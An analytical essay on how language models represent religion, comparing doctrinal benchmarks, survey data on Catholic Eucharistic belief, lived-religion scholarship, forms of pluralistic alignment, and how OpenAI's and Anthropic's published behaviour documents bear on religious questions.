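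Questions of religious law often have several right answers, while questions about the wording of a text usually have one. Sunni Muslims have four main schools of law, and Shia Muslims have their own. Hanafi jurists, for example, have traditionally allowed Muslims to eat fish but not crab, while Maliki jurists allow nearly all sea animals. If a model tells a user in Istanbul that Muslims may eat crab, it is giving the Maliki answer to someone in a mainly Hanafi country. The Maliki school is dominant in North and West Africa.

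Abdelaal and colleagues included a task to detect preferences for one school's rulings over another's, and found that these preferences vary between models. The task improves on a test with a single answer key, which would mark one school's ruling correct and the others wrong.

*IslamicLegalBench* (2026) also covers several schools, and tests whether models accept false premises. An invented example is "Why does Islamic law stop daughters from inheriting?", when daughters do inherit. Six of the nine models accepted the false premise more than 40% of the time, and the worst did so 86% of the time. Models that accepted more false premises also tended to do worse overall, with a correlation of −0.87. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.97 to −0.49, so the link is probably real but its strength is uncertain. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved only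 two of the nine models by more than one percentage point.

These tests measure knowledge of texts and rulings, but many Muslims don't think of themselves in those terms. In a Pew survey published in 2012, 56% of Indonesian Muslims described themselves as "just a Muslim" rather than as Sunni or Shia. A model could know every ruling of the Shafi'i school, which most Indonesian jurists follow, and still be unable to predict what those Indonesians eat, wear or believe.

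### How people do on a doctrinal test

*Few Signs of Spiritual Renewal* (2026), from the Cultural Research Center at Arizona Christian University, applies a doctrinal standard to people. Researchers asked 2,000 American adults 53 questions about belief and behaviour, and found that 4% had what the centre defines as a "biblical worldview", down from 12% in 1994. Since 62% of Americans are Christian, only about 6% of Christians meet the standard even if everyone in the 4% is Christian.

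*New Research Shows Even Committed Christians Struggle with Application* (Munsil, 2026) reports from the same survey that even the most biblically grounded Christians have trouble applying scripture to marriage, family and the sanctity of life. A model that answers as an average American Christian should therefore fail this test, which only a small minority would pass.

### What Catholics believe about communion

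The Catholic Church teaches that at Mass the substance of the bread and wine changes into the body and blood of Christ, while everything a person could see, taste or measure stays the same. The Church calls this change transubstantiation, and the Council of Trent set out the teaching in 1551.

In 2019, Gregory Smith of Pew reported on a survey that asked American Catholics what they personally believed about the bread and wine at Communion, regardless of the Church's official teaching. Given two choices, 31% said the bread and wine "actually become" the body and blood of Jesus Christ, and 69% said they "are symbols" of his body and blood.

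Pew also asked what the Church teaches, and half of Catholics got this right. The combined answers show two different reasons for departing from doctrine:

| | Personally believe they become the body and blood | Personally believe they are symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Know the Church's teaching | 28% | 22% |
| Don't know it | 3% | 47% |

Half of Catholics knew the teaching, and 56% of them accepted it. Among those who didn't know it, 6% held the same belief. So 22% of all Catholics knowingly disagreed with their Church, while a much larger group disagreed without knowing the teaching, and most of them thought they agreed with the Church.

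The Center for Applied Research in the Apostolate (CARA), which studies Catholic life and is based at Georgetown University, got very different results with other questions:

| Survey | How it measured belief | Share who believe |
|---|---|---|
| CARA, 2008 | A choice between Christ being "really present" and the bread and wine being symbols in which he is not present | 57% |
| Pew, 2019 | A choice between "actually become" and "are symbols" | 31% |
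| CARA, 2022 | Several questions, including one that people answered in their own words | 64% |

Differences in wording are a much likelier explanation than belief halving after 2008 and then doubling within three years. "Actually become" may suggest a physical change, which the Church doesn't teach. The word "symbols" is also a problem, because Catholic teaching describes the bread and wine as signs. A Catholic who thinks that they are symbols and that Christ is present in them had no suitable answer in Pew's survey. The choice was clearer in CARA's 2008 survey, because the second option explicitly ruled out Christ's presence.

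The two organisations measured related but different beliefs. CARA asked about Christ's presence in communion, so its 64% probably overstates how many Catholics accept the full doctrine. Lutherans also believe that Christ is truly present but reject transubstantiation, and someone with a Lutheran view would count as a believer in CARA's results.

In CARA's 2022 survey of 1,031 Catholics, 49% correctly identified the Church's teaching on the real presence, close to the 50% in Pew's survey. Since 64% of CARA's respondents believed in the real presence, at least 15% held the Church's belief without recognising it as the Church's.

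A model asked "What do Catholics believe about communion?" could therefore give any of these answers and be right by one standard:

| Standard | Answer that matches it |
|---|---|
| Church teaching | The bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ, though their appearance doesn't change |
| US Catholics, by Pew's question | 31% believe that they become the body and blood, and 69% that they are symbols |
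| US Catholics, by CARA's 2022 questions | 64% believe that Christ is truly present |
| US Catholics who attend Mass weekly | 63% accept the teaching by Pew's question, and 95% believe in the real presence by CARA's |

If a researcher scores a model on the share of Catholics who believe the teaching, an answer of 31% matches Pew's survey exactly but differs from CARA's by 33 points. If the researcher asks the model to answer as 100 American Catholics, about half of those answers should also be wrong about what the Church teaches. Reproducing that error rate will be hard for a model with flawless knowledge of the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching.

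When an ordinary user hasn't specified a standard, the most useful short answer starts with the teaching, identifies whose it is, and adds that surveys find between about a third and two thirds of American Catholics accept it, depending on the question. The answer should include the word "American" because the figures don't describe Catholics in Brazil or Nigeria.

### Religion as people live it

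Doctrine and surveys both reduce religion largely to statements that people accept or reject. Scholars of "lived religion" study what people do in kitchens, hospitals and streets. In *The Madonna of 115th Street* (1985), the historian Robert Orsi described the yearly festival of Our Lady of Mount Carmel in Italian Harlem, where people who rarely went to Mass walked in procession and brought the Madonna their family troubles. A catechism would explain little of why this mattered to them, and researchers going by weekly attendance would class many of them as barely religious.

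The sociologist Meredith McGuire argued in *Lived Religion* (2008) that a person's beliefs and practices need not form a consistent system, and that past struggles over authority produced the line between official and popular religion. Nancy Ammerman, also a sociologist, interviewed 95 people in Boston and Atlanta for *Sacred Stories, Spiritual Tribes* (2013). She also asked them to photograph places that were important to them and to record diaries. Religion came up in their stories about work, illness and pets as well as church.

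For communion, this approach would add details that neither standard in the table covers, such as a grandmother's first-communion photograph on the wall or a divorced man who stays in the pew while others go up. Studies of this kind can't supply percentages, because their samples are small and not random. Benchmark designers can use them to decide what to ask about, and readers can use them to judge whether a model's story about a Catholic family is believable.

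The American Academy of Religion included similar findings in its 2010 guidelines for public schools, which state that religions are internally diverse, change over time and are part of the cultures around them. Official teaching changes too. In 2018 Pope Francis revised the Catechism to call the death penalty inadmissible, so anyone grading with an answer key based on the previous text would now mark a correct answer wrong.

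The *Multi-model Interreligious Roleplay Archive* (2026), from the ZeMKI research centre at the University of Bremen, would let researchers test whether models reproduce this diversity. It contains 960 answers to a religious question. Four models each answered as six Christian and six Muslim theological personas, ten times per persona through the developer's programming interface and ten times through the ordinary website. If a model's answers differ no more between the six Christian personas than across ten answers from the same persona, the model is giving all six the same theology.

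### Why religious authorities reject polls as a standard

Many religious leaders would object to using a survey to correct a statement of doctrine. In a 2025 report, the Gospel Coalition complains that language models mistake "the common for the true and the frequent for the valid", and points out that opponents of slavery were once a minority. The Catholic Church gives ordinary believers a larger role, since it teaches that the faithful as a whole have a sense of the faith. But in *Sensus Fidei in the Life of the Church* (2014), the Vatican's International Theological Commission warned against equating this sense with majority opinion. After Pew's survey, the American bishops kept the doctrine and launched a three-year campaign in 2022 to teach it better.

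This reply is convincing for claims about doctrine. Even if 69% of Catholics think the bread and wine are symbols, the Catholic Church does not teach this. But the reply does not justify telling a user that nearly all Catholics accept the Church's teaching. It also works best for a church with a recognised authority. Hindus have no equivalent of the Pope, and delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention adopted the current Baptist Faith and Message by a vote.

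In The Gospel Coalition's *My Manifesto on AI and Religion*, Graham proposes a compromise for chatbots. When a user asks about a core belief, such as whether Jesus rose from the dead, the model would say that it is answering from the perspective of that religion's followers, explain the belief at length, and then offer other perspectives. Where followers disagree, it would summarise their views. He argues that this is better than having the model judge whether the belief is true, or compress the views of several religions and the sceptics into one short answer.

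The proposal doesn't settle how a model should describe Communion. The model should explain the real presence from a Catholic perspective if Church teaching determines what counts as a core belief, but should list Catholics' differing views if Pew's survey does. The Gospel Coalition's 2025 report has the same problem, because it recommends answering from "the consensus of its adherents" while warning against treating common opinion as truth. Both rules need to specify whether the agreement that counts is among a religion's teachers or its members.

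### What a benchmark has to specify

A doctrinal benchmark needs to name the text or body that sets the standard, the branch of the religion it applies to, and the date of the teaching. Labels such as "Christian" and "Islamic" are too broad for questions about communion or whether eating crab is permitted. Where recognised authorities differ, the answer key should accept each position if the model attributes it correctly.

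A benchmark about what believers say should specify the country, the year, the exact survey question and who counts as a member. For the Catholic example, that could mean adults in the United States who called themselves Catholic in 2019 and answered Pew's question. The prompt should also make clear whether it is about official teaching or believers' views. "What does the Catholic Church teach about communion?" and "What share of American Catholics believe that the bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ?" each have an answer that a researcher can check. "What do Catholics believe?" is ambiguous because it could refer to either the teaching or the survey result.

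## Whether matching the population is the right goal

Researchers who score models against surveys usually treat a closer match as better. That makes sense when a model stands in for survey respondents, but it is less clearly right when a chatbot answers a teenager's question about hell. Hardly anyone disputes that models should describe believers accurately, but people disagree about whether a model's own answers should express different opinions in the same proportions as the public does.

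### The case for matching

The argument for matching has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models inform very large numbers of people about religion.
2. A skewed picture of religion harms the people it misdescribes.
3. Population data are the least partisan standard for deciding whether a picture is skewed.
4. Models should therefore match population data.

ChatGPT alone receives about 70 million requests about religion a week, which is a good reason for models to be accurate. But more than half of these requests concern religious texts, practices and holidays, such as what Psalm 23 means or when Ramadan starts. For these requests, accuracy means getting a text or a date right rather than matching an opinion survey.

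The claim about harm is also plausible. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* draws on George Gerbner and Larry Gross, who argued in 1976 that groups missing from the media come to seem as if they don't exist. But matching can also cause harm. Suppose 20% of a country's people think that members of a small faith can't be trusted. A model that matched the public would express this view in one conversation out of five. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) lists this as a limitation of matching, because a model would often repeat common opinions, even harmful ones.

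Surveys are a useful standard because no church or AI company decides the answers and outsiders can check the methods. But somebody has to choose the population and the wording, and the share of American Catholics who accept their church's belief about communion was 31% with one question and 64% with another. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that the target is itself an estimate. A survey is still a better guide to what people believe than a developer's impressions or the mix of opinions in training text, though it can't show whether God exists.

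The conclusion is ambiguous, because a model could "match" the data either by reporting it correctly or by giving answers in the same proportions.

### Reporting beliefs and expressing them

About 80% of Americans say there is life after death. When users ask a model whether there is, it can report that about four in five Americans believe so, or it can answer "yes" in 80% of conversations and "no" in the other 20%.

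The premises support reporting how opinion divides much better than they support expressing each view in proportion to its share of the population. Chatbot users see one answer at a time, not the distribution. If opinion on the afterlife splits 80–20 and a model draws each answer independently, two people who ask about it will get opposite answers 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), as will one person who asks twice. None of them will learn the split from these answers, but a model could report it to all of them in one sentence.

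A model can report beliefs without expressing them, and Meister and colleagues found that models describe a group's opinions more accurately than they reproduce them. A model could also give answers in the right proportions but be unable to state those proportions, just as a typical voter may not know what most voters think.

A chatbot that expresses religious belief as often as the public does can also mislead users about itself. When a person says "I believe in God", listeners usually take it as a conviction. The chatbot produces the same sentence because of a random draw, and a lonely user could mistake it for shared faith. Kim and colleagues found that when small models' answers on religion moved closer to the American public's, the models also became more likely to claim to be conscious.

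A supporter of matching could reply that a chatbot with no faith of its own already leans toward unbelief, but that depends on what it says. A chatbot that says "I'm an AI and have no religion" is describing itself and takes no position on whether God exists. Answering the question about the afterlife with a flat "no" does take a position, one that about a fifth of Americans share.

### Three goals for a model

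Sorensen and colleagues separate three goals that people may have in mind when they want a model to represent many points of view. The researchers call them forms of pluralism:

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the range of reasonable views. For a question x, the model's answer should cover the whole set of reasonable answers, W(x). The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in politics for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.
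- **Steerable pluralism** means adapting to a stated viewpoint. Given a question x and a viewpoint a, the answer should faithfully reflect a.
- **Distributional pluralism** means matching a population. The model should be as likely to give each answer y as the chosen population G is: P_model(y | x) = P_G(y | x).

The table applies all three to the question "Is there life after death?"

| Goal | What the model would answer | How a researcher could score it |
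|---|---|---|
| Present the range | Christians and Muslims generally expect resurrection and judgement, and Hindus and Buddhists rebirth. Many non-religious people think death is the end, and others think nobody can know. | Compare the views in the answer with a list of reasonable ones |
| Adapt to a viewpoint | To a Muslim who asks what Islam teaches: God will raise the dead and judge them. | Ask knowledgeable Muslims whether the answer is faithful |
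| Match a population | "Yes" in 80% of conversations and "no" in 20%, if the population is American adults | Measure the distance from a survey |

Scoring the range of views in an answer takes two numbers. If there are five reasonable views and an answer presents four views, three of them reasonable, it has covered 60% of the reasonable views (3/5), and 75% of the views it presented are reasonable (3/4). A model could cover every reasonable view by listing everything anyone has ever believed, but the second number would then be very low.

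Success at one goal can mean failure at another. A model that gives every user the same careful summary of views on the afterlife presents the range well, but it never answers "yes" or "no", so its responses can't be compared with the survey. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* therefore treats meeting each goal as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. It also warns that a model may respond to a stated viewpoint without representing it faithfully. For example, a model might change its advice after a user says they are Sikh, but only by adding a stereotype about Sikhs.

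Presenting the range of reasonable answers still involves choosing a population, because somebody has to define "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. One of their suggestions is to poll people and set a minimum level of support. If the minimum were 5% of American adults, a view held only by Hindus, Muslims or Jews would not qualify. If it were 5% of the world's people, Hindu and Muslim views would qualify, but a view held only by Jews still wouldn't, because Jews are about 0.2% of humanity. A list of views on the afterlife that leaves out Judaism is a poor one, so for religion it would be better to have scholars and members of each tradition decide what belongs.

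### Objections to expressing beliefs in proportion

One objection to matching the population is that large religions would crowd out small ones. Hindus are 0.9% of American adults, so a chatbot that adopted each religion's point of view in proportion to its size would rarely adopt a Hindu one. After 50 conversations, a user would still have a 64% chance of never having seen it (0.991⁵⁰). Some models fall short of even this rate and hardly ever write a Hindu character when the character has a common American name. Matching would therefore be an improvement in some settings, but a user who asks about karma needs the Hindu view every time.

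A second objection is that a belief can be common without being true. Some philosophers since antiquity have argued that if nearly all peoples believe in gods, this is some evidence that gods exist. How much evidence it provides depends on how independently people reached the belief, and most people learn their religion from their families. Even if popularity were good evidence, it wouldn't justify giving each answer as often as people believe it. If 80% agreement made an afterlife probable, a model's answer to every user should be that it is probable. A model that matched the population would instead answer a fifth of the time that there is no afterlife.

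It is also unclear whom a general chatbot should match. Sorensen and colleagues raise this question about ChatGPT, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls "whose values" an important question that remains unaddressed. Christians are 62% of American adults but about 29% of the world's people. Matching each user's country would avoid imposing American opinion on everyone, but a Christian in Pakistan would then almost always get a Muslim answer.

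Matching could also slow changes in opinion. Suppose belief in an afterlife would fall by one percentage point a year without chatbots, and that each year 5% of people replace their own view with an answer from a model that still matches an old survey. If g is the gap between current opinion and the old survey, the yearly change is:

change = 1 − 0.05 × g

The change reaches zero when g is 20, so opinion would stop moving once it was 20 points from the old survey. These numbers are invented, and developers replace models too often for one to give the same answers for decades. In the short run, a model that matches current opinion would distort it less than one that always said "no", because on average its answers would leave the overall shares unchanged. But a model that reported the figures without telling anyone what to believe would have the same advantage.

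### The age of the universe

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* includes a hard case for anyone who wants models to mention religion more often. When asked how old the universe is, GPT-5.4 answered about 13.8 billion years and described the evidence. The paper treats this answer as incomplete. It says the question is deeply religious for many people, and that the answer fails to mention creation narratives, young-earth and old-earth creationism, or the long dialogue between cosmology and faith.

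This criticism has some merit. A student from a creationist family may ask how old the universe is because of an argument at home, and a number alone doesn't help with that. An answer could add, without weakening the science, that many believers accept the figure and that Georges Lemaître, one of the founders of the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest.

The age of the universe is a measured quantity, so an answer that gives only 13.8 billion years is correct and complete. Sorensen and colleagues call for a range of views only when a question has no single established answer. They warn against false balance, such as listing 6,000 years beside 13.8 billion, which might lead readers to think that the evidence left both open. But their definition of a reasonable answer could still admit the 6,000-year figure because it counts popular support, and Gallup has found that more than a third of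 Americans think God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years. Popular support should therefore count only where evidence hasn't settled the question.

The benchmark's own rules would also have excluded this question, because the researchers told their filtering model to discard questions that were mainly factual or scientific. It probably came from one of the organisations whose extra questions were added after the filtering. This one question doesn't undermine the results on grief or marriage, where no measurement can replace what a religion offers. But if the benchmark contains more questions like this one, a model could raise its score by adding religion to answers that don't need it.

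A better approach is to treat "How old is the universe?" and "What do religions teach about the age of the universe?" as separate questions. A model should give the same figure for the first whatever the user's faith, and should answer the second at length when asked.

### Whether a secular default is neutral

Wingate and colleagues write that secularism is "not necessarily neutrality". In their informal tests, models often suggested talking to a friend, teacher or coach but seldom to a pastor, priest or imam. Leaving out clergy implies a view about who can help. Users who rely on a chatbot for advice may gradually come to see clergy as people they wouldn't ask for help.

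The paper's other example, that models suggest meditation but not prayer, is less clear because the paper elsewhere lists meditation as a religious practice that earns full marks. Whether meditation is religious depends on who is doing it, so a count of religious words can't fully separate secular advice from religious advice.

Political philosophers distinguish neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect, as John Rawls did in *Political Liberalism* (1993). A rule that a chatbot must not mention religion unless the user does first can be neutral in aim, because it treats all faiths alike, but it affects users unequally. An atheist loses nothing, while a Catholic who feels guilty may miss a suggestion to go to confession. Rawls thought that a state could not achieve neutrality of effect, and a chatbot probably can't either, because any rule about religion will suit some users better than others.

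The opposite worry is that unrequested religion is intrusive. A woman who left a strict church may not want a chatbot to recommend prayer, and a man who was abused by a priest as a child may find it painful when a chatbot suggests seeing one. A model that guesses a user's religion from a name or country is stereotyping. Axios reports concerns that more religion could feel like proselytising and that leaving it out could make secularism the default.

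Some simple decision theory helps here. Let p be the probability that a user would welcome a mention of religion, b the benefit if they would, and c the cost if they wouldn't. Mentioning it is worthwhile on average when:

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (b + c)

If an unwelcome paragraph urging prayer does twice as much harm as a welcome one does good, more than 67% of people have to welcome it for the benefit to outweigh the harm. If a few optional words, such as "or a religious leader, if you have one", do a quarter as much harm as good, only more than 20% have to welcome them. In the omission study, 59% of people expected religion in answers about grief. People may not welcome what they expect, but if a similar share did welcome it, the brief mention would be worthwhile and the paragraph wouldn't. The dispute is therefore partly about how a model brings up religion, not only whether it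 does.

Wingate and colleagues recommend much the same thing. They suggest a model could present religious resources as one possible path or ask whether the user would like that perspective, and they don't want more religion in every answer. The Rev. John Paul Kimes of Notre Dame, a co-author of the paper, went further and told the press that AI "actively excludes religious voices". The study doesn't support the word "actively", because it measured what models left out and not why, and the paper says the results aren't evidence of anti-religious bias.

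### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

Both companies publish long documents on how their models should behave. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in either, so the rules that matter most for religion are general ones.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to give balanced, objective answers by default and to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion when a user asks. Developers can also set a point of view, so a diocese could offer an assistant that answers as a Catholic. Where there is no valid opposing perspective, OpenAI wants a straightforward answer without "false neutrality", which supports giving the age of the universe as 13.8 billion years. Under the *Model Spec*, a model may explain that a theory or practice has no factual support, but should not condemn it wholesale or try to persuade the user.

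One of OpenAI's examples, the jirga, comes close to religion. A jirga is a council that settles disputes under Pashtun customary law in Afghanistan. The approved answer explains why people value these councils and mentions human rights criticisms. The rejected answer says that modern courts should probably replace them. A model could follow the approved answer's approach when describing a rabbinical court or a sharia council.

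Two other OpenAI rules seem only partly relevant to omission. OpenAI describes refusing to discuss a polarising topic as "itself a form of agenda", and counts deliberately withholding important information as a kind of lying. A chatbot that leaves prayer out of advice on grief hasn't refused to discuss it, and there is no evidence that it is withholding anything deliberately. The omission may make the advice less useful without breaking either rule.

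OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither mentions a change to the rules on objectivity. The August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for questions that wrongly assume, for example, that Islamic law stops daughters from inheriting. In October 2025, OpenAI had added guidance on responding to "ungrounded beliefs" when users show signs of delusion or mania. The release notes don't explain how a model should distinguish such beliefs from ordinary religious experience, and a user who says that God spoke to them last night could be describing either.

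Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) puts more weight on honesty. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and with no more confidence than it has. This rules out claiming a randomly chosen faith so that its answers match a survey. The word "sincerely" seems to leave room for playing a Catholic character or explaining a doctrine from a believer's perspective. Claude may also keep its opinions to itself, and Anthropic wants it to do so by default on contested political topics such as abortion.

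Anthropic's rules give Claude reasons both to raise religion unasked and to avoid doing so. Claude should volunteer information if it reasonably concludes that the user would want it, which could include telling a dying patient's family about the hospital chaplain. But it should not moralise when nobody has asked for ethical guidance. The document also has a passage on even-handedness, quoted in learntechmaury's *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, which concerns fairness "across the political spectrum" and respect for a wide range of perspectives. The passage gives no specific guidance on how to treat a Jehovah's Witness and a Catholic who are both thinking of leaving their church.

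Neither company makes matching a population its goal. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it doesn't want to end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It could avoid that role by matching the population, which would let the public decide what models say, but it instead relies on instructions from users and developers within limits it sets. These documents describe how the companies want models to behave, and only tests can show whether the models do.

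### Approximating neutrality

Researchers increasingly treat neutrality as a matter of degree. Maarten Buyl and colleagues compared 19 models and found that their ideology varied systematically with the region they came from. They concluded that maximal neutrality may be "fundamentally impossible to achieve". Jillian Fisher and colleagues agree in a 2025 paper on political neutrality in AI, but argue that systems can approximate it, for example by declining to answer, presenting several reasonable views or disclosing their bias.

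The same techniques have different drawbacks when applied to religion. Declining to discuss religion would treat all faiths equally but would fail the millions of people who ask about scripture each week. Presenting several views works well for questions about the afterlife but would be tiresome for a Muslim who only wants to know how to make up a missed fast.

Some researchers are building systems to present a range of views. In Modular Pluralism, a 2024 method by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, a general model works with smaller models that represent particular communities, and a summary combines their output. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give several perspectives without a separate summariser. An advantage of Modular Pluralism for religion is that Sikhs, for example, could inspect and correct the Sikh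 model, although the summariser could still reduce their contribution to half a sentence.

Another option is to have many chatbots that are open about their point of view. *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) describes hyder.ai, a chatbot built on Shia sources. Its founder, Raza Merchant, says that general models often lacked the context to answer a Shia Muslim accurately, and that his system tells users where scholars disagree. Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion at Dalhousie University, questions how groups that train such models shape people's understanding of the tradition. A general chatbot's slant may be hidden from users. Labeling a chatbot as Shia makes its point of view clear, but its answers still depend on someone's choice of scholars.

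### A goal for each use

Much of the disagreement about matching comes from applying one goal to every use of a model. Sorensen and colleagues recommend different goals for different applications, and their recommendations carry over to religion fairly well:

| Use | Goal that suits it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating survey respondents | Match a named population | Answers within each religious group, as well as the total |
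| Reference answers | Report beliefs and teachings, and present the range where there is no settled answer | Surveys for beliefs, and recognised texts or authorities for teachings |
| Personal advice | Adapt to a faith the user has stated, and otherwise mention religion briefly as one option where it is relevant | Whether users of different faiths, and of none, find the advice helpful |
| Fiction | Follow the user's description, and otherwise vary characters' religions | Shares over many stories, and whether each character is believable |

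Matching the population is essential only for simulation. If simulated Catholics all accept their church's teaching on communion, the results are wrong, however well the model explains that teaching. For fiction, population shares are only a useful check on what a model writes by default. For reference answers and advice, a model that expressed each belief as often as people hold it would be worse than one that described those beliefs accurately.

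The same chatbot usually has to serve all four uses, so it has to infer from the request which one applies. Instruction tuning makes models better assistants but worse at estimating opinion where people are divided. Researchers who need the public's mix of beliefs can often estimate it more closely by asking the model for percentages, and the chatbot then doesn't have to profess beliefs at random to everyone else.
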